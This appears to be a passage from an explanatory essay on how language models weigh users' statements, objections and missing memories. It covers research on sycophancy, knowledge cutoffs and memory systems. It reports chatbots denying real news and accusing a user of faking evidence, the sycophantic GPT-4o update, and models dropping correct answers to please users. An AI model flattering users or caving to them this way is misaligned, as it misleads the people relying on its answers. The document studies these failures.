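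Wording strongly affects how models respond, and they do worst with statements about memory. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested ten downloadable models on the same 1,000 KaBLE statements, half of them false, using 18 phrasings. With "I believe", the models acknowledged true beliefs more often than false ones, by 28 percentage points on average. With "I vaguely remember", they acknowledged 83 per cent of true memories and 33 per cent of false ones, a gap of 50 points. With "I seriously doubt", they acknowledged doubts about false statements more often than doubts about true ones, by 14 points.

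Nguyen and Salim argue that the models confuse two tasks, checking the fact when the question is about the user. In a sample of written reasoning, the models mainly checked whether the statement was true in 43 per cent of answers. When the statement was false, those answers were right 25 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the rest. After the researchers added a sentence telling the models to answer the question about the user's belief and not to check facts, the models acknowledged false "vague memories" 62 per cent of the time, up from 33 per cent. An instruction that required fact-checking lowered the rate to 25 per cent.

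The experiment's odd question may exaggerate the problem. Few people say "I vaguely remember that X" and then ask whether they vaguely remember it, and a human might also guess that the speaker wanted to know about X. But some models answered the same question well. When it used "I believe" and the belief was false, Gemma 3 27B answered correctly 97 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 93 per cent. The more recent Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B was correct only 33 per cent of the time, so newer models aren't necessarily better at this.

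Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models. Some of these have scores on a different test, which covers what a given person believes and who has which information. On its strictest measure, which requires consistent answers to several versions of a question, the best model of 2023 scored 12.3. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports 67.4 for GPT-5.5 and above 60 for Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, against 87.5 for humans. That is a large improvement, but questions about another person resemble the ones about Mary, which models already found easier.

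If a user says "I don't remember that scene", it would be a mistake to reply "Yes, you do, it's in the second act." Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a management researcher quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, wants a system to register what the speaker believes before it checks the fact. An assistant can do both in one reply by accepting that the user doesn't remember the scene and adding that the screenplay includes it.

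### "I had that side effect"

Suppose a study follows 1,000 patients who take a drug, and 10 of them get a rash. An assistant tells a user that about 1 per cent of patients get one. The user replies, "That can't be right. I had it."

The assistant should readily accept that the user had a rash. It has no evidence against this, and its own answer implies that 10 in every 1,000 patients could truthfully say the same, so the user's experience doesn't contradict the figure. If the assistant counts the user as one more patient in the study, the count goes from 10 in 1,000 to 11 in 1,001, and the estimated rate rises from 1.0 to about 1.1 per cent. A user who says "I took it for years and never had a rash" changes the estimate even less, because 99 patients in 100 would report the same thing. The count becomes 10 in 1,001, which still rounds to 1.0 per cent.

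One case matters more when there has been little research. If the only study had 20 patients and none of them got a rash, adding a user who did would move the estimate from zero to 1 in 21, or nearly 5 per cent. Even if none of 1,000 patients in a study got a rash, the drug could still cause rashes. If the true rate were 3 in 1,000, about one in twenty studies of that size would have no cases.

Treating the user as one more patient gives their experience too much weight, because it assumes that the assistant came across them at random, and people who ask about a rash have often had one. Suppose that 1 per cent of patients get a rash and half of them ask an assistant about it, while only one in a hundred of the other patients ask. Of every 1,000 patients, about 15 then ask, and 5 of those have had the rash. An assistant that estimated the rate from its own conversations would put it at about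 a third instead of 1 per cent.

Selection of this kind also makes each report weaker evidence about the rate. A randomly chosen patient is twice as likely to have had the rash if the true rate is 2 per cent as if it is 1 per cent. Among patients who ask about rashes, the chances of having had one are about 50 and 34 per cent, so a report of a rash is only 1.5 times as likely at the higher rate. Many such reports can still reveal a problem that a study missed, but someone has to collect them and work out how many patients took the drug and how many of those affected would have come forward. An assistant cannot collect the reports or work out these numbers in a single conversation.

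The cause of this user's rash is also uncertain, since people get rashes without taking the drug. Suppose the study gave a dummy pill to another 1,000 patients. If 8 of them got a rash, the drug probably accounts for only about 2 of the 10 cases among patients who took it, so there is roughly a 20 per cent chance that it caused the user's. If only 1 did, the chance is about 90 per cent. The user's rash would look and feel the same either way, so the user, who has no comparison group, can't tell which situation applies.

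Some details of a single case can help identify its cause. If the rash appeared the day before the first tablet, the tablets didn't cause it, and the user's word is good evidence of the timing. If the rash cleared up when they stopped the drug and came back when they started again, the drug is a much more likely explanation, because a coincidence would have had to happen twice. But a drug that clearly caused one person's rash may still cause rashes in very few people.

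### Events after the model's training

A model learns nothing from training about events after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. A user who has glanced at a newspaper may know more about last week than the model does, but assistants have told such users that they were wrong.

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that the model, whose training data ended in 2024, rejected his statement that the date was 17 November 2025. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results, it accused him of uploading AI-generated fakes and listed "dead giveaways" in the images. He then realised that he hadn't switched on the search tool. Once he did, the model accepted the date and apologised.

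Some chatbots gave a similar response on 3 January 2026, hours after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. *Wired* asked the free versions of several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the replies. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation had caused confusion. Perplexity, an AI search service, also rejected the premise. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

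Both denials rest on a missing memory, in this case the model's. Its training text could not have included a report of Maduro's capture, so the lack of one is no evidence against the capture, just as not remembering something from the film is no evidence against it when the person has never seen the film.

The capture was still an unlikely event, and an assistant could reasonably have doubted it at first. Suppose it gave such an event one chance in 1,000. Hours after a real capture, many people ask why it happened, while on an ordinary day almost nobody asks except pranksters and people fooled by a hoax. If the question is 2,000 times as common when the capture has happened as when it hasn't, the odds that it happened rise from 1:999 to about 2:1. These figures are invented, but they show how a user's question can be enough evidence to make a startling event more likely than not. The question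 also gives the assistant a good reason to search before it answers.

Karpathy's date should have been much easier to accept, because people always use a model after its training data ends. Gemini 3 came out more than ten months after the end of 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that the version of ChatGPT that denied Maduro's capture had a cutoff of September 2024 and was still in use sixteen months later. A model that allowed for such delays would have expected a later year before Karpathy said anything. Gemini 3 instead appears to have dismissed his articles as forgeries because of its belief about the date, which is the double counting Elizabeth Fricker warns against.

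Search can solve this problem, but only when the assistant uses it. CJR put *Wired*'s question to ChatGPT on 5 January, and it searched the web and answered correctly. The model was very unlikely to have had new training in two days, so CJR concludes that the failure was in how the system decides when to search. Searching costs money and slows the reply, so most products search only when an automated system classifies a question as needing it, and companies don't disclose how that system works. A Perplexity spokesperson told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". A question that sounds far-fetched can therefore get less checking, even though those are the questions an out-of-date model most needs to check.

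Some developers also tell their models how to handle the time since their knowledge cutoff. Anthropic starts every conversation in its Claude apps with a system prompt, a set of written instructions. The version in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the cutoff as the end of June 2026, includes the current date, and tells Claude to answer as a well-informed person from June 2026 would if talking to someone from today. Claude should neither confirm nor deny claims about later events that it can't verify without search, and should suggest turning search on. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the published versions apply to some chats with search off, and that chats with search on use unpublished versions.

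A system prompt can also supply the missing news directly. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with American export controls. It later added a notice about this to the system prompt of a model whose training had ended before the suspension, instructing the model to confirm the suspension rather than deny it.

A sensible default for a model without search is to neither confirm nor deny claims about events after its training cutoff, but it shouldn't treat every such claim as equally likely to be true or false. "There was an election in France last month" and "France has abolished elections" may both describe events after the cutoff, but the second needs much more evidence.

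When an assistant searches for an event and finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how widely the event would have been reported. If a president had been captured yesterday, thousands of news sites would have reported it, so an empty search would be strong evidence that it didn't happen. If a user says that the café on their street closed this morning, an empty search shows almost nothing. The assistant may have an old web page listing the café's opening hours, but the user has more recent evidence from having just stood outside it.

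### "I'm a nurse"

Some users support an objection by mentioning their job. "I'm a nurse" is a claim about the user's own life, so an assistant can usually accept it. The claim helps settle a dispute if nurses are more accurate than other people about the matter in question.

Suppose a user and the assistant disagree about a yes-or-no question on how hospital staff give a certain drug. The assistant answers such questions correctly 90 per cent of the time, nurses 85 per cent and other users 60 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, the earlier formula for disagreements gives the assistant about an 86 per cent chance of being right when it disagrees with other users, but only 61 per cent when it disagrees with nurses. If three in ten of the people who say they are nurses are not, the assistant is right in about 72 per cent of its disagreements with people who say so. Saying "I'm a nurse"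 is therefore still useful evidence, even though the assistant can't check it and some people lie.

Nurses may also have seen many patients, so their experience can help estimate how often a side effect occurs. If a nurse has cared for 200 patients on the drug in the earlier example and 20 of them got a rash, adding them to the study gives 30 cases in 1,200, or 2.5 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent after adding one patient's report. But the nurse's patients may be sicker than those in the study, and people rarely keep an exact count. A nurse may also remember the patients who had a rash and forget some of those who didn't.

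When a nurse says "I've never seen anyone get a rash from it", the missing memory covers many patients. Suppose the assistant has no study to consult and is 90 per cent confident that the drug gives 1 patient in 100 a distinctive rash, with the alternative being that it never does. If the nurse has looked after 300 patients on the drug and would have noticed and remembered every rash, a rate of 1 in 100 would leave about a 5 per cent chance (0.99^300) of seeing none. The assistant's confidence should then fall to about 31 per cent. If the nurse would have missed half of the rashes, it should fall only to 67 per cent. If the disputed rate is 1 in 10,000, a nurse with 300 patients would have a 97 per cent chance of seeing no cases even if the drug does cause the rash, so never having seen one is very weak evidence against it.

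A user's work experience doesn't help settle a dispute about something outside that work. A nurse is no more likely than anyone else to know which film a scene comes from, except perhaps when the assistant has misdescribed an operation in it. Nurses also do very different kinds of work, and one who has spent twenty years in an eye clinic may never have given the drug in question. Even within their own field, nurses can't tell from one patient's rash what caused it, although they may be better than other people at recognising what kind of rash it is.

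Expertise adds less when the assistant's answer already draws on people with the same expertise and more data. If the answer comes from a guideline that specialists wrote using trials with thousands of patients, a nurse's general impression is unlikely to outweigh it. But a nurse might say, "They changed that guideline last month, we had training on it." The nurse is then reporting a particular event that nurses are among the first to hear about, and that may have happened after the model's cutoff. The guideline in the model's training text is no evidence against this report, because its wording would be the same whether or not anyone had since replaced it.

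## How do language models respond to doubt, denial and named alternatives?

Language models often change an answer when a user objects, even if the objection contains no evidence. The new answer depends mainly on whether the user names an alternative. If the user names one, many models adopt it, whether or not it is correct. If the user only expresses doubt, a model may abandon a correct answer or fix a wrong one. Which is more likely depends a good deal on how much the model can reason before answering again.

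### Early research and the GPT-4o update

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, traces this research back to Perez and colleagues, who found in 2022 that models tend to adopt views a user states, even wrong ones. The tendency grew with model size and with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's responses and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in assistants from several companies and traced part of it to those comparisons, because raters sometimes preferred a response that agreed with the user and training then rewarded agreement. Also in 2023, in the FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues replied to models' answers with "Are you sure?" The models changed many answers and their accuracy fell. The question may have influenced the models partly because a user who agreed would be unlikely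 to ask again, as *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) points out.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable responses. The company thinks this reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The update did well in OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update.

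Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model's safety tests, calls sycophancy "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6 but notes a slight increase in replies that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. A user trying to identify a half-remembered film can't predict a model's answers from this overall judgment, because a model may resist flat denials and still adopt any title the user suggests.

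### Separating the doubt from the answer

A user who says "That's wrong, it's B" disagrees and also supplies an answer. Tran tested the two separately. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. Tran then continued each conversation with several different user messages, keeping the first answer the same, so that any difference in the second answer came from the user's message.

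| User's second message | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Right afterwards (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 5 | 0 | 114 |
| Says the answer is correct | 8 | 2 | 113 |
| "I think that's wrong" | 71 | 12 | 60 |
| States the right answer | 10 | 57 | 166 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | 15 | 65 | 169 |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 | 43 |
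| Objects and gives a wrong answer | 30 | 0 | 89 |

After the bare challenge, the model abandoned 60 per cent of its right answers and corrected only 15 per cent of its wrong ones, so its accuracy halved. Tran thinks this looks more like added randomness than a considered update. A film assistant that behaved this way would often respond to "I think that's wrong" by replacing film A with another wrong title.

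When the user stated an answer without raising any objection, the model often changed its own answer, whether the user was right or wrong. It adopted the right answer on 70 per cent of the questions it had got wrong, and abandoned 65 per cent of its right answers when the user stated a plausible wrong one. A named answer can be strong evidence, but the similar rates suggest that this model hardly distinguished good suggestions from bad ones, even though it had answered the second group of questions correctly by itself.

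Whether such a model gains from users' suggestions depends on how often the users are right. The model would gain 47 right answers if every user named the right answer, and lose 76 if every user named a wrong one. If users are equally accurate on the questions the model got right and those it got wrong, the two effects balance when users are right about 62 per cent of the time, which is close to the model's own accuracy of 59.5 per cent. This is roughly what one would expect if the model copied users' answers, since copying helps when the user is better informed than the model and does harm otherwise.

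Adding an objection to a wrong answer made that answer less persuasive, with 30 losses instead of 77. Adding one to a right answer made little difference, and at least 80 per cent of the apparent losses in that condition were scoring errors. So the objection seems to have made the model a little better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the two messages also differed in wording, and Tran didn't test why the plainer statement of a wrong answer was more persuasive.

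The results also held for less blunt phrasing. Tran tried 27 everyday paraphrases, and those that named the right answer repaired ten times as many answers as those that named none. The hedged "I think it's" followed by the right answer repaired 29.5 per cent of all answers, about as many as the plain statement, while "I think you might be off" repaired 4.5 per cent.

Other models also readily accepted right answers, but some were much better at rejecting wrong ones. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, answered about 140 of the 200 trivia questions correctly. It abandoned only 8 of those answers when the user objected and gave a wrong answer, but corrected 50 of its roughly 60 errors when the user objected and gave the right one. Llama-3-8B abandoned 56 right answers after wrong suggestions and corrected 48 errors after right ones.

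### Errors that survive a second try

Tran also followed the 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong after being asked to answer again. Repeating the request until the fifth turn corrected two, and continuing to the tenth corrected three. Starting a fresh chat corrected none. This was almost certain to happen, because Tran had the models choose the most probable next word at every step, which nearly always produces the same answer to the same question. Consumer assistants usually add some randomness, so a fresh chat may help their users more often.

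Letting the model abstain didn't fix the errors either. When told it could abstain if it wasn't confident, it abstained on 94 per cent of the persistent errors but also on 62 per cent of its correct answers. When it still answered a question from the persistent errors, the answer was always wrong. An "I don't know" message from the user corrected five of the persistent errors, while supplying the right answer corrected between 75 and 95 per cent of them, depending on the wording.

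Tran repeated this test on four models, having decided in advance that a repair rate of 15 per cent without a supplied answer would count against the finding. No observed rate reached that level under the planned scoring, although one for Llama-3-8B did when a language model helped judge the answers. In larger follow-up samples, asking again, starting afresh and offering the option to abstain each repaired at most about 2 per cent of errors. But an empty prompt of the "I don't know" kind repaired about 12 per cent for both Llama-3-8B (35 of 298 errors) and Qwen2.5-32B (32 of 269).

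Users rarely know the right answer, so Tran also tested whether a search could supply it. A standard method ranked sentences from reference documents by how well their words matched the question. When given the top-ranked sentence, the models corrected only 22 to 27 per cent of their persistent errors. They corrected their answers on 90 of 111 questions when the sentence contained the right answer, compared with 20 of 330 when it didn't.

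Sentences without the answer also reduced accuracy. On questions that a model had twice answered correctly, adding such a sentence lowered accuracy from 100 per cent to between 30 and 78 per cent, depending on the model. A film assistant that responds to an objection by searching could have the same problem. It may drop A because a review of the film doesn't mention the disputed scene, although few reviews mention any particular scene.

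Tran suggests checking whether evidence contains the answer before using it as a correction. This works in an experiment, where the researcher knows the answer, but an assistant usually doesn't know it. When Tran replaced the known answer with the model's own answer, the check let through so little useful evidence that only 2 to 12 per cent of errors were repaired. When the question is about a film, an assistant can at least check whether a source describes the scene and names the film it comes from.

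### Confidence that falls whatever the user says

A missing memory should often lower an assistant's confidence without changing its answer. Testing whether models do this requires a measure of confidence, and Tran found that common measures disagree. When Qwen2.5-7B stated its confidence as a number, that number fell by an average of 0.10 both after the user asked again and after the user said the answer was correct. It fell by 0.15 when the user supplied the right answer, even though the model's accuracy rose to 84.5 per cent. This model's stated confidence mostly followed the length of the conversation. Phi-4's stated confidence rose after each of the four main messages.

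Tran got better results with a different measure, which was to ask Qwen2.5-7B whether its latest answer was true and record the probability it gave to "true". That probability hardly changed when the user asked again or agreed, but it fell by about 0.85 when the model abandoned a right answer for a user's wrong suggestion. The model had therefore adopted answers that it rated as very probably false when asked about them separately. An assistant could use a check like this before announcing a change of mind, though Tran measured it in detail on only one set of questions.

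Tran also trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether its first answer was right. After the user's second message, the classifier's score rose both for wrong answers that the model kept and for new right answers. The score seemed to track whether the model was holding to an answer, regardless of whether that answer was right. This result held on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B but not for the other four models tested. Most of Tran's findings are exploratory, and both hypotheses fixed before the study began missed their targets.

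All these experiments used short factual questions in English. Most of the models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and none was a leading commercial assistant. Tran also told the models to answer briefly, which gave them little chance to work out whether an objection was right.

### Room to reason before answering again

In Lee's experiment, a model answered a four-option question and the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model then wrote a reply before choosing a final option. Lee varied how much the model could write by capping the reply at either 96 or 1,024 tokens (roughly 70 or 770 English words). The questions came from MMLU, a test of academic and professional subjects, and ARC-Challenge, a test of school science.

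Lee's formula gives the net effect of a challenge as (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*, where *a* is the share of answers right at first, *c* is the correction rate and *k* is the cave rate. The challenge helps on balance when *a* is below the break-even accuracy, *c*/(*c* + *k*).

| Model and test | Reply limit | Right at first | Cave rate | Correction rate | Break-even accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
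| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | 59% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | 76% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | 63% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | 77% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | 93% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | 74% | −1.2 |

For Qwen3-4B on MMLU with long replies, the break-even accuracy is 0.432/(0.432 + 0.136), or 76 per cent. The model started below that, at 66 per cent, and its accuracy rose. With short replies, the break-even accuracy is 59 per cent. The model started above that and lost 1.3 points, which could be chance. The longer limit raised the correction rate far more than the cave rate. For Tran's bare challenge to Qwen2.5-7B, the same formula gives a break-even accuracy of only about 20 per cent, and the model started at 59.5 per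 cent.

The rule must match the signs in the table because it is arithmetic on the same counts. It predicts something new only if the two rates carry over to other questions, and they don't carry over well. Qwen3-4B began with 86 per cent right on ARC, so its MMLU rates would predict a loss of 5.6 points there. It actually gained 3.9 points because it caved much less often on these easier questions.

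The improvement may also come more from the long replies than from the challenge. Lee took the first answer directly from the model's probabilities for the four letters, without letting it reason, so the reply to the challenge was its first chance to work through the question. Lee reports no comparison in which the model could reason at the same length without being challenged. An assistant that reasons carefully before its first answer might gain much less from "Are you sure?"

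The multiple-choice format makes correction easier too. A model that drops a wrong option and picks another at random will be right one time in three. Chance alone can't explain a correction rate of 43 per cent, but it could account for much of the 12 per cent rate with short replies. When a user rejects film A, thousands of other films remain, so an assistant with no second candidate is much less likely to guess the right one.

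Lee's results also show that an opening concession is a poor sign that a model has changed its answer. When OLMo-2 7B gave long replies, it opened 80 per cent of them with a concession such as "You're right", but it abandoned only 19.7 per cent of its correct MMLU answers.

Models were more likely to give in when they were less confident initially, as one would hope. But Qwen3-4B also gave up 11.3 per cent of the right answers to which it had assigned at least 90 per cent probability. A model should usually keep such an answer when the user objects without giving a reason or evidence, unless it finds a real problem when it reasons again.

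### Attempts to stop caving without stopping correction

Lee first instructed Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, but this had no measurable effect on either rate. Lee then tried activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity as it runs. Lee derived the pattern from the average difference between cases where the model kept a right answer and cases where it abandoned one.

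At one setting, steering cut Qwen3-4B's cave rate from 6.1 per cent to zero, but it also cut the correction rate from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent, so accuracy stayed the same. The model had become less likely to change its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. In OLMo-2 7B, the steering pattern worked no better than a random one.

Steering only when the first answer is right would help, but it requires knowing which answers are right. With perfect knowledge, this would have raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 6.9 points. Lee used a classifier that guessed from the model's internal activity whether the first answer was right, and gained at most 0.4 points. The classifier ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 81 per cent of the time, which wasn't accurate enough to achieve a larger gain.

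To save computing time, Lee ran most of these tests without giving the model room to reason, which may have made the problem harder. When replies were short, a classifier trained to distinguish errors the model kept from errors it corrected could also partly predict which right answers the model would abandon. When replies were long, the classifier added nothing to what the model's confidence already predicted. Abandoning right answers and correcting errors may therefore be easier to separate in a model that can finish reasoning, but Lee didn't test steering under those conditions.

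### When an assistant stores the user's view

Assistants that keep notes on their users can also carry a user's opinion from one conversation into the next. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then asked models a related question. Some models saw the whole earlier conversation, while others saw only the notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from it. The researchers counted how often a model that answered correctly without any context switched to the answer the misconception favoured.

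On science and medicine, GPT-5.2 did this in 1.1 per cent of cases with the full conversation and 2.6 to 3.7 per cent with notes. On moral questions with a clear popular consensus, the rate rose from 5.7 per cent to 41.2 per cent with Mem0, the memory system with the largest effect. Factual answers were much more stable, which is reassuring for disputes about films, but notes still more than doubled the rate on science and medicine.

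Bensal and colleagues attribute much of the increase to Mem0 recording what users believed but mostly omitting the assistant's objections from its notes. Mem0's effect on moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the misconception or criticised it. But if the user had accepted the criticism, the rate fell from 42.1 to 6.9 per cent.

When users had expressed a correct view, models given Mem0's notes corrected 86.7 per cent of their initial errors on moral questions, compared with 72.3 per cent for models given the full conversation. But in matching conversations where the user was wrong, the notes raised the rate at which models adopted the user's view from 15.5 to 43.7 per cent. The notes therefore increased the influence of wrong views more than that of right ones. Replacing them with a summary that covered both speakers cut the adoption rate in the main moral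 test from 41.0 to 12.8 per cent.

This kind of compression could distort a user's report that they don't remember something. Suppose a user says they don't remember a scene from A, and the assistant finds it in the screenplay. A memory system might save only "User says the scene isn't in A." That note would turn a missing memory into a denial and omit the screenplay, and a later conversation would start from the denial. Bensal and colleagues didn't test this case, but Mem0 averaged fewer than two short notes per conversation on the moral questions, which leaves little room to record the difference.

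*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher failure rates. The researchers gave 18 models stored beliefs and then asked questions that called for an objective answer. The median model failed on 97.8 per cent of them, and the best, GPT-5.2, on 59 per cent. These aren't everyday rates, because the researchers used an automated search to find cases that made models fail, and counted a model as failing if even one of three replies was sycophantic. Models deferred inappropriately to the user in an average of 92 per cent of the cases where the user's notes claimed expertise.

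When Pulipaka and colleagues filtered out notes that didn't closely match the question, sycophantic failures fell from 88 to 14 per cent. But failures to use helpful notes rose from 20 to 97 per cent, because the filter had removed nearly all the notes.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), 38 students used a chatbot for two weeks, and the researchers condensed each student's messages into a profile. They then asked models for advice about personal conflicts, based on Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a response as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Including a profile raised the rate of sycophantic responses by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The rate did not change significantly for Llama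 4 Scout or GPT 5.1.

The full conversations had much less effect than the profiles on the three models that changed. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, may matter more than the facts about the user. Llama 4 Scout also became more agreeable after unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the user, so a long context alone can have an effect. The study covers advice, where sympathy has some value, and doesn't show that profiles make models concede factual points.

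### Missing memories and their proxies

None of these experiments includes a user who claims to have been present at an event or who says they don't remember something. Lee says that pushback from users with a stated identity is untested. The evidence on negative recollections is therefore indirect, and each experiment leaves out part of what the film viewer says.

The bare challenge is the closest match to the viewer's reply, since both reject an answer without supplying another. Tran's results suggest that a small model with little room to reason would often drop film A and seldom find the right film. But the viewer gives a reason, "I've seen A", that "I think that's wrong" lacks, so a model might reasonably give the viewer more weight. The "I don't know" message is worded like a missing memory, but its sender is talking about the answer to a question and doesn't claim to have witnessed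 anything. Stored expertise is closer to having seen the film, but Pulipaka and colleagues tested it only where deferring was wrong, so their results can't show whether models defer more to people who really are better placed to know.

A direct test would keep the question and the first answer fixed and change only what the user says about their viewing. One user might say, "I had A on while I was cooking, and I don't remember that scene," and another, "I've seen A thirty times, and I don't remember that scene." If the model starts with a credence of 0.90 in A and believes both users, its credence should stay above 0.8 for the first and could fall to about 0.32 for the second. If it changed its answer equally often for both, it would be responding to the objection but ignoring how likely each user was to remember the scene. The test would need to include questions the model had answered incorrectly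 as well as correctly, and give it enough room to reason about the difference between the users.

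## When a model gives way, is it pleasing the user or treating the claim as evidence?

When a user doesn't remember a scene, an assistant might drop film A for either of two reasons, and its reply would look the same. It may be trying to please the user, since human raters sometimes reward agreement and training passes that preference on to the model. Or it may be treating the user's memory as evidence and giving it too much weight, as it might with a mistaken encyclopedia.

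The two explanations predict different behavior in other situations. If the model is seeking approval, its answer should depend on who holds the opinion and whether that person will read the reply. If it is treating the claim as evidence, its answer should depend on how reliable the source seems and how sure the model was beforehand.

### The user's opinion compared with a stranger's

Atwell and colleagues start by asking a model for probabilities. In one of their tasks, two people are negotiating. X is the outcome that they reach a deal, and E is the news that both are willing to compromise. The model states the probability of X before the news, the probability of E if there is a deal, and the probability of E if there isn't. By Bayes' rule, these three figures determine what the probability of X should be after the news:

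P*(X|E) = P(E|X)P(X) / [P(E|X)P(X) + P(E|not X)(1 − P(X))]

Suppose the model's estimates are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3. The formula then gives 0.3/(0.3 + 0.15), or 0.67. If the model's direct answer is 0.75, it has moved further from 0.5 than its own estimates justify.

The model then gives the probability again with an opinion attached. In one version, a named stranger believes there will be a deal because of the news. In the other, the user does ("I believe..."). The measure of interest is the difference between the two in log odds:

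user effect = log(odds of X after the user's opinion) − log(odds of X after the stranger's opinion)

A user effect of zero means the user is no more persuasive than the stranger. With natural logarithms, an effect of 0.69 means the user's opinion makes the odds twice as high as the stranger's opinion does.

The models forecast how conversations would end, judged whether an action was moral, and judged whether behaviour was socially acceptable. In the social acceptability task, the evidence was the country where the behaviour took place. The table gives the results when each model stated each probability once.

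| Model | Stranger's opinion compared with none | User's opinion compared with the stranger's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

All six models shifted further toward an opinion when it came from the user than when it came from a stranger, and the difference was statistically significant for each. It ranged from roughly triple the odds for the smallest Llama to about 8 per cent higher odds for GPT-4o mini. A researcher who compared the user's opinion only with no opinion would have called GPT-4o mini's whole shift sycophantic, although most of it also appeared when a stranger held the opinion.

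The second column of figures is more reliable because only the speaker changes. In the version with no opinion, the prompt tells the model to suppose that the news is true, while in the other two the news appears only as someone's reason for an opinion. That difference may be why a stranger's support slightly lowered the probability for the two Llama models.

In these tasks the user and the stranger give the same reason, so a model has little cause to trust one more than the other. But a user who has watched a film knows more about it than a stranger who hasn't, so a model would be right to trust the user more.

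### Consistent, but with what?

Atwell and colleagues also measure how far each probability a model states is from P*, the value that Bayes' rule gives from the model's other figures. The typical gap was about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, with or without the user's opinion, so the models were far from following Bayes' rule even when no one was trying to influence them.

The user's opinion made little difference to the average gap because it had opposite effects in different cases. If a model's probability was above P* and the opinion pushed it higher, the gap grew. If the probability was below P*, the same push usually narrowed the gap. For GPT-4o mini, the gap grew by 0.097 in the first case and shrank by 0.104 in the second. Atwell and colleagues describe the second effect as a distortion that happens to compensate for another, since social pressure raised a probability that was too low.

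The standard has two limits. P* accounts for the news but gives no weight to the opinion, so a model that reasonably learned something from the opinion would score as less rational. The test also checks a model's probabilities only against one another, so a model can be consistent and still badly wrong. Suppose a model starts at 0.90 for film A, and its probabilities imply that even devoted fans remember only one scene in ten. If a fan doesn't remember the scene, the consistent answer is just below 0.90. But if such fans actually remember 95 per cent of scenes, the right answer is 0.32.

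The first remedy that Atwell and colleagues tried was calibration, which adjusts stated probabilities to match how often things turn out to be true. They corrected the priors against known outcomes, then multiplied the odds after the evidence by the same factor:

new odds after evidence = old odds after evidence × (corrected prior odds / original prior odds)

Correcting the priors alone made the models less consistent, while correcting both made them more consistent. But calibration can't remove the user effect, because the same factor multiplies the odds after the user's opinion and the odds after the stranger's, so it cancels when one compares them. Consistent with this, the effect went from 0.62 to 0.61 for Llama 3.2 3B and didn't change for GPT-4o mini.

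The second remedy was further training, tested on Llama 3.2 1B. One method, BayesSFT, trained the model on 600 of its most consistent answers and taught it to give the same answer whether the prompt contained no opinion, a stranger's opinion or the user's. The other, BayesDPO, showed it pairs of candidate answers and rewarded the one closer to P*. Both methods made the model more consistent and shrank the user effect, from 1.16 to 0.12 with BayesSFT and to 0.41 with BayesDPO.

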